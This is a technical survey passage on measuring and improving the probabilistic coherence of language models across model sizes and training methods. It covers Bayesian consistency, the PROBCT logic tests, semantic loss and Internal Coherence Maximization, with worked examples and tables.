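The coefficient is a correlation, so it doesn't measure this shortfall. A model whose updates were always exactly half as large as they should be would score 1 and still contradict itself. Imran and colleagues accepted this because the measure they tried first, the average squared difference between expected and observed updates, gives a perfect score of zero to a model that assigns every token the same probability. Flattening a model's probabilities improves that error measure without making the model more coherent.

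They suspect that this explains an earlier negative result. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, both of which had further training after pretraining. GPT-4 did better on several consistency checks but not on the Bayesian one, which Fluri and colleagues blamed on the reversal curse. Imran and colleagues object that the curse should then have affected their own results too, and suggest that the error measure penalised GPT-4 for being more confident. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the reversal curse affects facts that text states in one order, while writers can easily mention a favourite author and a taste in books in either order.

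### Transitivity falls with size

Richardson and colleagues tested base models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters on a set of logical relations called PROBCT, and the larger models often did worse. The test items come from two databases of facts. For negation, exactly one of "A Golden Retriever is a dog" and "A Golden Retriever is not a dog" should be acceptable. For forward implication, if it is acceptable that something is a dog, it should also be acceptable that it is a mammal. For transitivity, if "A Golden Retriever is a dog" and "Every dog is a mammal" are both acceptable, "A Golden Retriever is a mammal" should be too. Two further tests cover categories and places that exclude each other.

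The test requires the probability that a word is an acceptable continuation, so Richardson and colleagues convert the model's next-word probabilities in three steps.

1. Turn the word's raw probability p into odds, p/(1 − p).
2. Multiply the odds by e^C, where C is the entropy of the "nucleus", the most probable tokens that together cover, for example, 95% of the probability. The factor e^C estimates how many continuations are plausible.
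3. Turn the odds back into a probability.

If fifty words are equally likely, each has a raw probability of 0.02 and a converted value of 0.505. A word whose probability is average among the plausible continuations therefore has a converted value near one half, however many plausible continuations there are.

For "airplane", Richardson and colleagues report converted values of 0.58 after "A computer is not an" and 0.001 after "A computer is an". Applying the formula to the probabilities and entropies in the same example gives about 0.23 and 0.002. Both pairs show a much higher value after the negated prompt, but the difference between them matters for the scoring.

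To score an item, they treat the converted probabilities as independent and compute the probability that the logical relation holds. The item passes if this probability exceeds what coin flips would give, which is 0.5 for negation and the exclusion tests, 0.75 for implication and 0.875 for transitivity. The table shows the percentage of items that the smallest and largest models in each family passed.

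| Test | Gemma-3, 270M → 12B | Llama-3, 1B → 8B | Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 81.0 → 40.4 | 52.7 → 35.2 | 76.4 → 56.4 |
| Forward implication | 79.7 → 45.2 | 68.7 → 50.0 | 82.8 → 64.1 |
| Negation | 18.5 → 19.2 | 23.1 → 22.7 | 17.2 → 20.9 |
| Exclusive categories | 48.7 → 54.7 | 64.0 → 60.0 | 58.2 → 65.9 |
| Exclusive places | 18.5 → 23.8 | 31.5 → 16.1 | 9.1 → 12.6 |

The declines in transitivity and implication also appeared with two other conversion methods, and negation scores stayed low. Results on the places test varied much more between methods. The largest Gemma-3 model passed 23.8% of that test's items with the main method and 59.4% with one alternative.

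Negation scores stayed between 15.9% and 23.1% across all twelve models. A negation item passes only when one of its two converted probabilities is above one half and the other is below, so in about four items out of five, both were on the same side. The models may have largely ignored "not", as the masked models of 2020 seemed to. The conversion could also be the cause. Under the conversion formula, the "airplane" item would fail because both values are below one half, although the model clearly prefers the word in the sentence where it is correct.

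Older evidence suggests that size alone does little to help models handle negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Truong and colleagues ran GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. Larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, or were even less so. Only instruction tuning, a form of later training, made models more sensitive to it.

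### How both trends can be right

The fall in transitivity and implication scores can be explained without assuming that larger models are less logical. An implication fails only if the model gives the premise a high probability and the conclusion a low one, so a model that hasn't learned the premise passes easily. Richardson and colleagues give the example of *Ctenocephalides felis*, the cat flea. After "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of", the smallest Gemma-3 model gave "flea" a converted probability of 0.07 and "insect" 0.78, which passes. The 12-billion-parameter model gave "flea" 0.83 and "insect" 0.03, which fails badly even though that model has learned more about the animal.

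The averages shifted in the same way. From the smallest to the largest Gemma-3 model, the mean converted probability of the specific premise rose from 0.53 to 0.70, while the mean for the general conclusion fell from 0.70 to 0.45. In Llama-3, the premise's mean barely changed and the conclusion's fell from 0.66 to 0.50.

A plausible cause is that writers who name a species usually go on to state its nearest category. For example, they more often call a satsuma a type of mandarin than a type of fruit. Next-token probabilities must sum to 1, so a model that matches such text better gives less probability to "fruit". Richardson and colleagues measured the shift but did not count how often text states each fact, so this explanation is an interpretation.

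The conversion does not fully undo this. Suppose an accurate model gives "flea" 60% and eight other words, including "insect", 5% each. The entropy is about 1.5 nats, so the conversion multiplies the odds by only 4.5, which gives "flea" 0.87 and "insect" 0.19. The implication then holds with probability 0.30, far below the pass mark of 0.75. Suppose a much less accurate model gives "flea" 0.1% and "insect" 3%, with an entropy of 4 nats. Its converted values are 0.05 and 0.63, and the implication holds with probability 0.98. If writers continue the sentence in the first model's proportions, that model has zero excess loss but fails the test, while the less accurate model passes.

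Richardson and colleagues' stricter scoring supports part of this reading. It requires every true statement in an item to be acceptable, which removes the credit for ignorance. With this scoring, transitivity no longer fell with size in Gemma-3 (40.8% for the smallest model, 45.1% for the largest) or Qwen3 (58.9% and 59.6%), though it did not rise much either. It still fell in Llama-3, from 64.5% to 51.3%. So ignorance of the premises explains much of the decline in Gemma-3 and Qwen3 but not in Llama-3, where the decline comes from the loss of probability on general conclusions.

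The Bayesian coefficient avoids this problem by design. Its prior and posterior are ratios of the probabilities of two rival answers to the same prompt, so the probability of other words cancels out. The answers are always of the same kind, such as two novelists, and never a species and its wider category. A model that follows the text more closely can therefore do better on one test and worse on the other.

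Both tests are also limited to the probabilities of words in a continued sentence. Neither involves asking a base model "Is it the case that *p*?" and comparing its credence with its answer to the negated question. The paraphrase results come closer to measuring contradiction in the ordinary sense, and they show slow improvement with model size.

### Models with further training

Results on chat models mix the effects of pretraining and later training, but they show that larger models still contradict themselves, and that how much they appear to do so depends heavily on how their credences are measured.

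Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave Qwen3.8-27B, a chat model with its reasoning mode switched off, 160 items that each have exactly one of three labels. For each label, they asked the model whether it applies and, separately, whether it does not. When they read the probabilities of "yes" from the first token of each answer, the sum of the two differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model instead wrote its probabilities as numbers, the average difference fell to 0.122, and the model more often accepted both statements (47 pairs) than rejected both (10 pairs). A trend across model sizes would mean little if researchers measured the credences of small and large models in different ways. Li and colleagues add that another group found GPT-5 almost perfectly consistent on claims and their negations.

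Some of the best results come from models that write out their reasoning. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, these models updated almost exactly as Bayes' theorem requires in a simple setting with a known answer, while models that did not write out their reasoning drifted far from the correct values after a few pieces of evidence. The hypotheses, priors and evidence were all in one dialogue, so the test measures consistency within a context, where a model can calculate the answer in its text. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, found average differences of up to 30% between a model's stated posterior and the correct update of its own prior, and reported that even accurate and well-calibrated models were inconsistent.

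Other comparisons favour the more capable models but don't separate the effect of size from that of other differences between models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) looks for outward conflicts, such as calling an event 60% likely and then refusing a bet on it at two to one, and reports far fewer in the most capable models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) finds that among models of up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were *less* consistent across paraphrases (correlation −0.51), while among models of 16 to 150 billion, the more accurate ones were more consistent (+0.79). Weak models can be consistently wrong, so a small model may become less consistent as it starts to get some wordings right.

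Dragonevskiy measured models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their credences were close to coherent within one question format. Across formats, and between claims and their negations, the credences were inconsistent enough that a bettor could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. The worst case was the 7-billion-parameter model on facts it was uncertain about.

Comparing a base model with its own chat version separates the two influences better. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) does this for Mistral models, using questions that test whether a model's answers fit together logically. Coherence rose somewhat with size, and the instruction-tuned versions did about as well as the pretrained ones. In the negation benchmarks of Truong and colleagues, by contrast, only instruction tuning helped.

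## Changing pretraining so that contradictions cost something

If the next-token loss does not compare separate contexts, a training method that does should make a model's answers agree more than increasing its size does. The cleanest test would train two models of the same size on the same text, one with a comparison between contexts and one without, and then ask both the same questions in separate contexts. The work below approximates this test in several ways, but most of it measured accuracy rather than coherence.

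### Related documents in one context

A training block usually holds short documents picked at random, so the earlier ones don't help a model predict the later ones. *In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) fills each block with documents on similar subjects and leaves the loss unchanged. The method links each of 235 million web documents to its nearest neighbours in meaning, traces a path through the links that visits every document once, and cuts the path into blocks of 8,192 tokens.

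Putting related documents in the same training block makes the loss on the second document depend on the first. But this rewards the model for learning how often related documents agree, rather than for agreement itself. Suppose encyclopedias affirm a claim A 95% of the time and forums affirm it 40% of the time. A block holds two answers from the same kind of source, both kinds are equally common, and nothing else in the text identifies the source. The best predicted probability that the second answer is "yes" is then 78.7% after a "yes" and 44.2% after a "no". Using the first answer lowers the loss on the second by 0.058 nats on average. A model that always repeated the first answer would mispredict the second 29% of the time.

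Shi and colleagues trained models with 0.3 to 7 billion parameters on 306 billion tokens. The table compares their 7-billion-parameter model with one trained on the same documents in random order.

| Test | Random order (%) | Related documents together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, question alone | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| TriviaQA, question alone | 49.3 | 48.0 |
| Natural Questions, with ten retrieved passages | 28.5 | 32.2 |
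| TriviaQA, with ten retrieved passages | 48.1 | 51.6 |
| NQ-Swap (context conflicts with what the model knows) | 39.6 | 45.8 |
| MemoTrap (instruction conflicts with a memorised phrase) | 48.4 | 56.2 |

The model made better use of text in its context, but it answered no better when it had only the question. Shi and colleagues suggest that it memorised less. None of their tests compares answers to the same question in two separate contexts. The last two rows could mean that such answers would disagree more, because a model that follows its context more faithfully will change its answer more readily when one context contains a false passage and another does not.

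### New documents written from related ones

In-context pretraining can only join documents that fit in one block. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, put the relation between documents into new text, which the model then trains on one document at a time. They observe that the standard objective treats each document as an independent sample, even when two documents are related, such as a research paper and the code that implements it.

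1. Pretrain a model in the ordinary way and find pairs of similar documents in its training text.
2. Train the model further to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. Give it documents from the corpus, collect what it writes, and pretrain a new model on the real and synthetic text together.

Yang and colleagues explain the second step with a hidden concept *c* that both documents share:

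P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ_c P(d₂ | c) · P(c | d₁)

To predict d₂ well, the model has to infer the concept from d₁, which ordinary pretraining never requires across documents. In the example of the two answers about A, the kind of source corresponds to *c*, and the formula gives the same 78.7% and 44.2%.

The new model reads the synthetic document without the one that prompted it, so what the first model learned about a pair of documents can affect a prediction in a separate context. Yang's thesis reports average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks, and the amount of computation is the same across each row. The baseline repeated its limited real text 20 times, and the last column shows what far more real text would have added.

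| Training run | Repeated real text | Gain from synthetic text (points) | Gain from more real text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.66% | 2.32 | 5.54 |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.35% | 0.84 | 1.73 |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.29% | 1.32 | 2.26 |

The other three benchmarks measure how well the models predict held-out text, so none of the nine tests coherence. The method would probably have only a limited effect on coherence. Given documents that affirm A 67.5% of the time, a perfect synthesizer would produce text that affirms A equally often, since 0.675 × 78.7% + 0.325 × 44.2% is 67.5%. The method would restate the same split of opinion in more wordings. That could help with facts that too few contexts mention, but it would not change the target where sources disagree.

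A real synthesizer also makes mistakes. Automated fact-checking found verifiable errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents from the smaller run and 8.7% from the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. Synthetic text made up 37.5% of the smaller run's training tokens, so some of the synthetic documents probably contradicted the real ones.

Another method in Yang's thesis, EntiGraph, targets missing links more directly. If a small corpus relates A to B in one place and B to C in another, a model may learn both relations but not the one between A and C. EntiGraph has a language model identify the people, places and ideas in the corpus and write new text about how pairs of them are related. Further pretraining on this text raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on questions about the corpus from 39.49% to 56.22%, without access to the corpus during the test.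 Paraphrasing the corpus raised accuracy much more slowly. Most of the text came from GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, but text from a weaker model gave a similar trend at lower accuracy. The test again measured accuracy, but it shows that generated text can supply links between separate documents that the plain corpus leaves untrained.

### A loss term for logical relations

A more direct approach is to write the logical relation into the loss. In the 2018 method that Richardson and colleagues build on, the *semantic loss* treats each of the model's predictions as an event that either holds or does not. It multiplies the events' probabilities as if they were independent, adds up the probability of every combination that satisfies a logical formula F, and takes minus the log:

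semantic loss = −ln P(F)

For a claim and its negation, F requires exactly one "yes". If the model says "yes" to "Is A true?" with probability *a* and to "Is A false?" with probability *b*, then P(F) = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. Because P(F) depends on both answers together, it can differ between models with the same next-token loss.

| "Yes" to "Is A true?" | "Yes" to "Is A false?" | Sum | P(F) | Semantic loss |
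|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.654 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.734 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.545 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.416 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are Model 1 and Model 2, and the coherent one now has the lower loss. In the next two rows, however, the incoherent 0.9 and 0.3 have a lower semantic loss than the coherent 0.7 and 0.3. This is because the formula depends on the probability that exactly one answer is "yes", which is higher for confident answers than for hesitant ones. The semantic loss therefore pushes towards certainty as well as coherence. If writers affirm A 70% of the time, and training adds the semantic loss to the next-token loss on the two answers with equal weight, the combined loss is lowest when the credence in A is 0.83 in both contexts. The model would be coherent, but its credence in A would be higher than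 the 70% rate in its text.

Penalizing the deviation of the two probabilities' sum from 1 avoids this problem, because every coherent pair has zero penalty. Dragonevskiy proposes a related training objective based on Dutch books. With one-unit bets on a claim and its negation, the guaranteed profit equals the distance of the sum from 1.

Richardson and colleagues ask whether logical constraints would teach a model more than ordinary text does. They define a constraint's informativeness as

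I(F) = −log₂(share of all true/false combinations that satisfy F)

The negation constraint carries 1 bit because two of the four combinations satisfy it. An implication carries 0.415 bits because three of the four do, and transitivity carries 0.193 bits. Ordinary likelihood is a special case of the semantic loss, in which F says that every observed token is a valid continuation. For *n* tokens, only one of the 2ⁿ combinations satisfies this formula, so it carries *n* bits, the most that any satisfiable formula about the same predictions can carry. They conclude that replacing likelihood with weaker constraints may not give a stronger training signal.

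It is less clear how much this matters for training. They prove that if a model satisfies a constraint F at least as often as chance, the gradient of the semantic loss is at most 2^I(F) times the gradient of P(F). That factor is 2 for negation and 1,024 for ten observed tokens. But it is only an upper limit, and they say that a more informative constraint need not give larger or better updates. They also write the gradient as a product that contains 2^I(F), but the other factor is the chance of satisfying F at random divided by P(F), so the informativeness cancels and leaves the ordinary derivative of a logarithm.

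The comparison also covers only formulas about the same predictions. Richardson and colleagues give the example "When driving, it is not safe to drink alcohol". Training on this sentence makes "alcohol" more likely after the negated opening, but the sentence contains no prediction after "When driving, it is safe to drink". A constraint linking the two openings carries only 1 bit of information, but the sentence gives no information about the second opening. Their analysis therefore gives a reason not to replace the next-token loss, but little reason not to add constraints on contexts that the text doesn't include. They did not train models with these losses at scale, so the PROBCT scores describe models that had only ordinary pretraining.

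### Training on a model's own text

A model can also train on text it wrote. Betz and Richardson report in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023) that their pretrained models were globally inconsistent and became more coherent after this kind of self-training.

Training a model on its own answers does not by itself make those answers more consistent. Suppose a model says "yes" to "Is A true?" 80% of the time, and we train it on many of its own sampled answers. The target distribution is the model's own, so its excess loss is zero and the average training step changes nothing. To reduce contradictions, the training must also move information from one context to another.

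One way to penalize contradictions is to have the model answer both "Is A true?" and "Is A false?" in one document, then train on each question and its answer separately. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.8 when asked "Is A true?" first and 0.6 when asked "Is A false?" first, and its second answer always agrees with its first. If half of the documents start with each question, 70% of them affirm A. After the documents are split, both questions have a target probability of 0.7 for A, so training removes the contradiction. Training on the whole documents would change nothing on average, because the model would be trained to predict each answer in the same context in which it produced it.

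This method uses the model's ability to agree with itself within a document, which pretraining does reward, to improve agreement between separate contexts. It adds no information about whether A is true. If the model had started with credences of 0.2 and 0.1 in a true claim, it would end at 0.15 in both contexts, so its credences would agree but still be too low.

### Answers that predict one another

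Self-training takes whatever answers the model happens to write. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a good set of answers first. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with a base model and a few thousand unlabelled items, such as claims to mark true or false. It scores a whole set of labels D by

U(D) = α · Σ_i ln P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled items) − (number of inconsistent pairs)

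The sum is the *mutual predictability* of the labels. For each item x_i, the model gets the other items and their labels in its context and assigns a probability to the label y_i. The score is high when the other labeled items make each label likely. The last term counts pairs that break a simple rule, for example that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem cannot both be right. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms and is usually 20 to 50.

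There are far too many possible sets of labels to check them all, so the search starts with eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It repairs any inconsistency this creates and occasionally accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck. Researchers then finetune the model on the final labels, and the finetuned model judges new items one by one.

| Task | Finetuned on benchmark or human labels | Internal Coherence Maximization | CCS |
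|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, is the answer true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K, is the solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca, which reply is better? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

Each Alpaca label came from a single human annotator, which may explain why the method outperformed the labels. CCS, an earlier method, uses simple consistency alone to find a direction in a model's internal states. It trains only a small probe, so the comparison does not isolate the difference between the two scores, but consistency by itself evidently identified the truth much less well.

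Without examples, the same base models often did no better than guessing, even with a carefully designed prompt. The search did not use the correct labels, so most of the information about truth and correct arithmetic that the finetuned models used must already have been in the pretrained weights. Wen and colleagues considered whether the benchmarks had leaked into the pretraining text, which would weaken this conclusion, but they could not check because Llama's corpus is not public.

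The finetuned models' accuracy limits how incoherent their answers can be, although the paper did not measure coherence. When two incompatible claims both get the label "true", at least one label is wrong. At 90.9% accuracy, this can happen in at most 18.2% of non-overlapping pairs, while chance accuracy would set no limit.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) gives a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the log of their joint probability, which multiplies the probability of the first answer by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Coherence in this sense is broader than obeying the probability axioms, since it depends on which answers the model expects to find together. To search for a coherent set, the paper's algorithm repeatedly picks one question and draws a new answer to it given the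 current answers to all the others.

The example of encyclopedias and forums shows how a joint score differs from separate ones. Encyclopedias affirm A 95% of the time and an unrelated claim B 90% of the time, while forums affirm them 40% and 20% of the time. Suppose that 60% of the text on these subjects comes from forums and the rest from encyclopedias. When asked about each claim separately, the best predictor gives "yes" a probability of 62% for A and 48% for B, so its most probable replies are "yes" for A and "no" for B.

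| Answers to A and B | Joint probability | Mutual predictability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 39% | −0.67 |
| No, no | 29% | −0.85 |
| Yes, no | 23% | −1.81 |
| No, yes | 9% | −3.11 |

Both joint scores favor answering "yes" to both questions, because 85.5% of encyclopedia writers answer that way. Only 9.5% of them answer "yes" and then "no", compared with 32% of forum writers. The predictor has learned nothing new about A or B. Pretraining had already taught it which answers go together, but this didn't show when each question was asked separately.

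Qiu and colleagues prove that choosing answers this way amounts to preferring the set with the shortest description under the pretrained model. They also prove that, among methods that penalise long descriptions, a lower bound on worst-case accuracy is highest when the model used to describe the answers is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct ones. In practice, a pretrained model is the closest one available. Pretraining is therefore the source of the supervision, as they say, and a joint score can only bring out what the pretrained model already predicts well. Their experiments are preliminary.

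### Coherent falsehoods and lost differences between sources

As the last row of the semantic-loss table shows, a coherence term does not penalize a model that is certain of a falsehood and certain that its negation is false. Mutual predictability helps only if true answers predict each other better than false ones do. In the example of A and B, if forums supply 80% of the text, both joint scores are highest for "no" to both, whichever source is right. A misconception with its own vocabulary and supporting claims could also score highest, much as a consistent false rule does as well as a correct one.

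The TruthfulQA result is somewhat reassuring, because the questions target common misconceptions and the method still labelled about nine in ten answers correctly. The prompt asked whether a claim was true, and Llama 3 had evidently learned a concept of truth strong enough to outweigh the popular errors. In another test, Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. The method finds whichever concept the model uses most readily for the task, and it did no better than chance here because nothing in pretraining connected good poems with the sun.

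Removing the consistency rule made little difference on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every item the same label, which makes each label easy to predict. Wen and colleagues also cite Farquhar and colleagues' argument that many features other than truth satisfy consistency, so a method that relies on consistency alone can find the wrong one.

The second objection is that predicting text correctly sometimes requires a model to disagree with itself between contexts. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes an "incoherent encyclopedia" written by three types of author. One type believes a set of propositions 𝒜, another believes a different set ℬ, and a third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. A loss term that forced the model to hold one credence per proposition across contexts would raise the prediction loss on text by the first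 two types, because their beliefs differ. It would also misrepresent the third type, who contradict themselves.

A designer could avoid much of this by applying the term only between contexts with the same speaker, so that encyclopedias could still differ from forums while each became consistent about a claim and its negation. That requires knowing who is speaking, which raw web text often does not reveal. The designer could instead apply the term only to questions about what is true, and leave predictions of what people write alone. But a base model answers such questions by predicting what people write. The wording in Wen and colleagues' prompt, "I think this claim is", is also the start of a sentence that some writer might finish, so the answers the term would make consistent depend on which writer the model expects.
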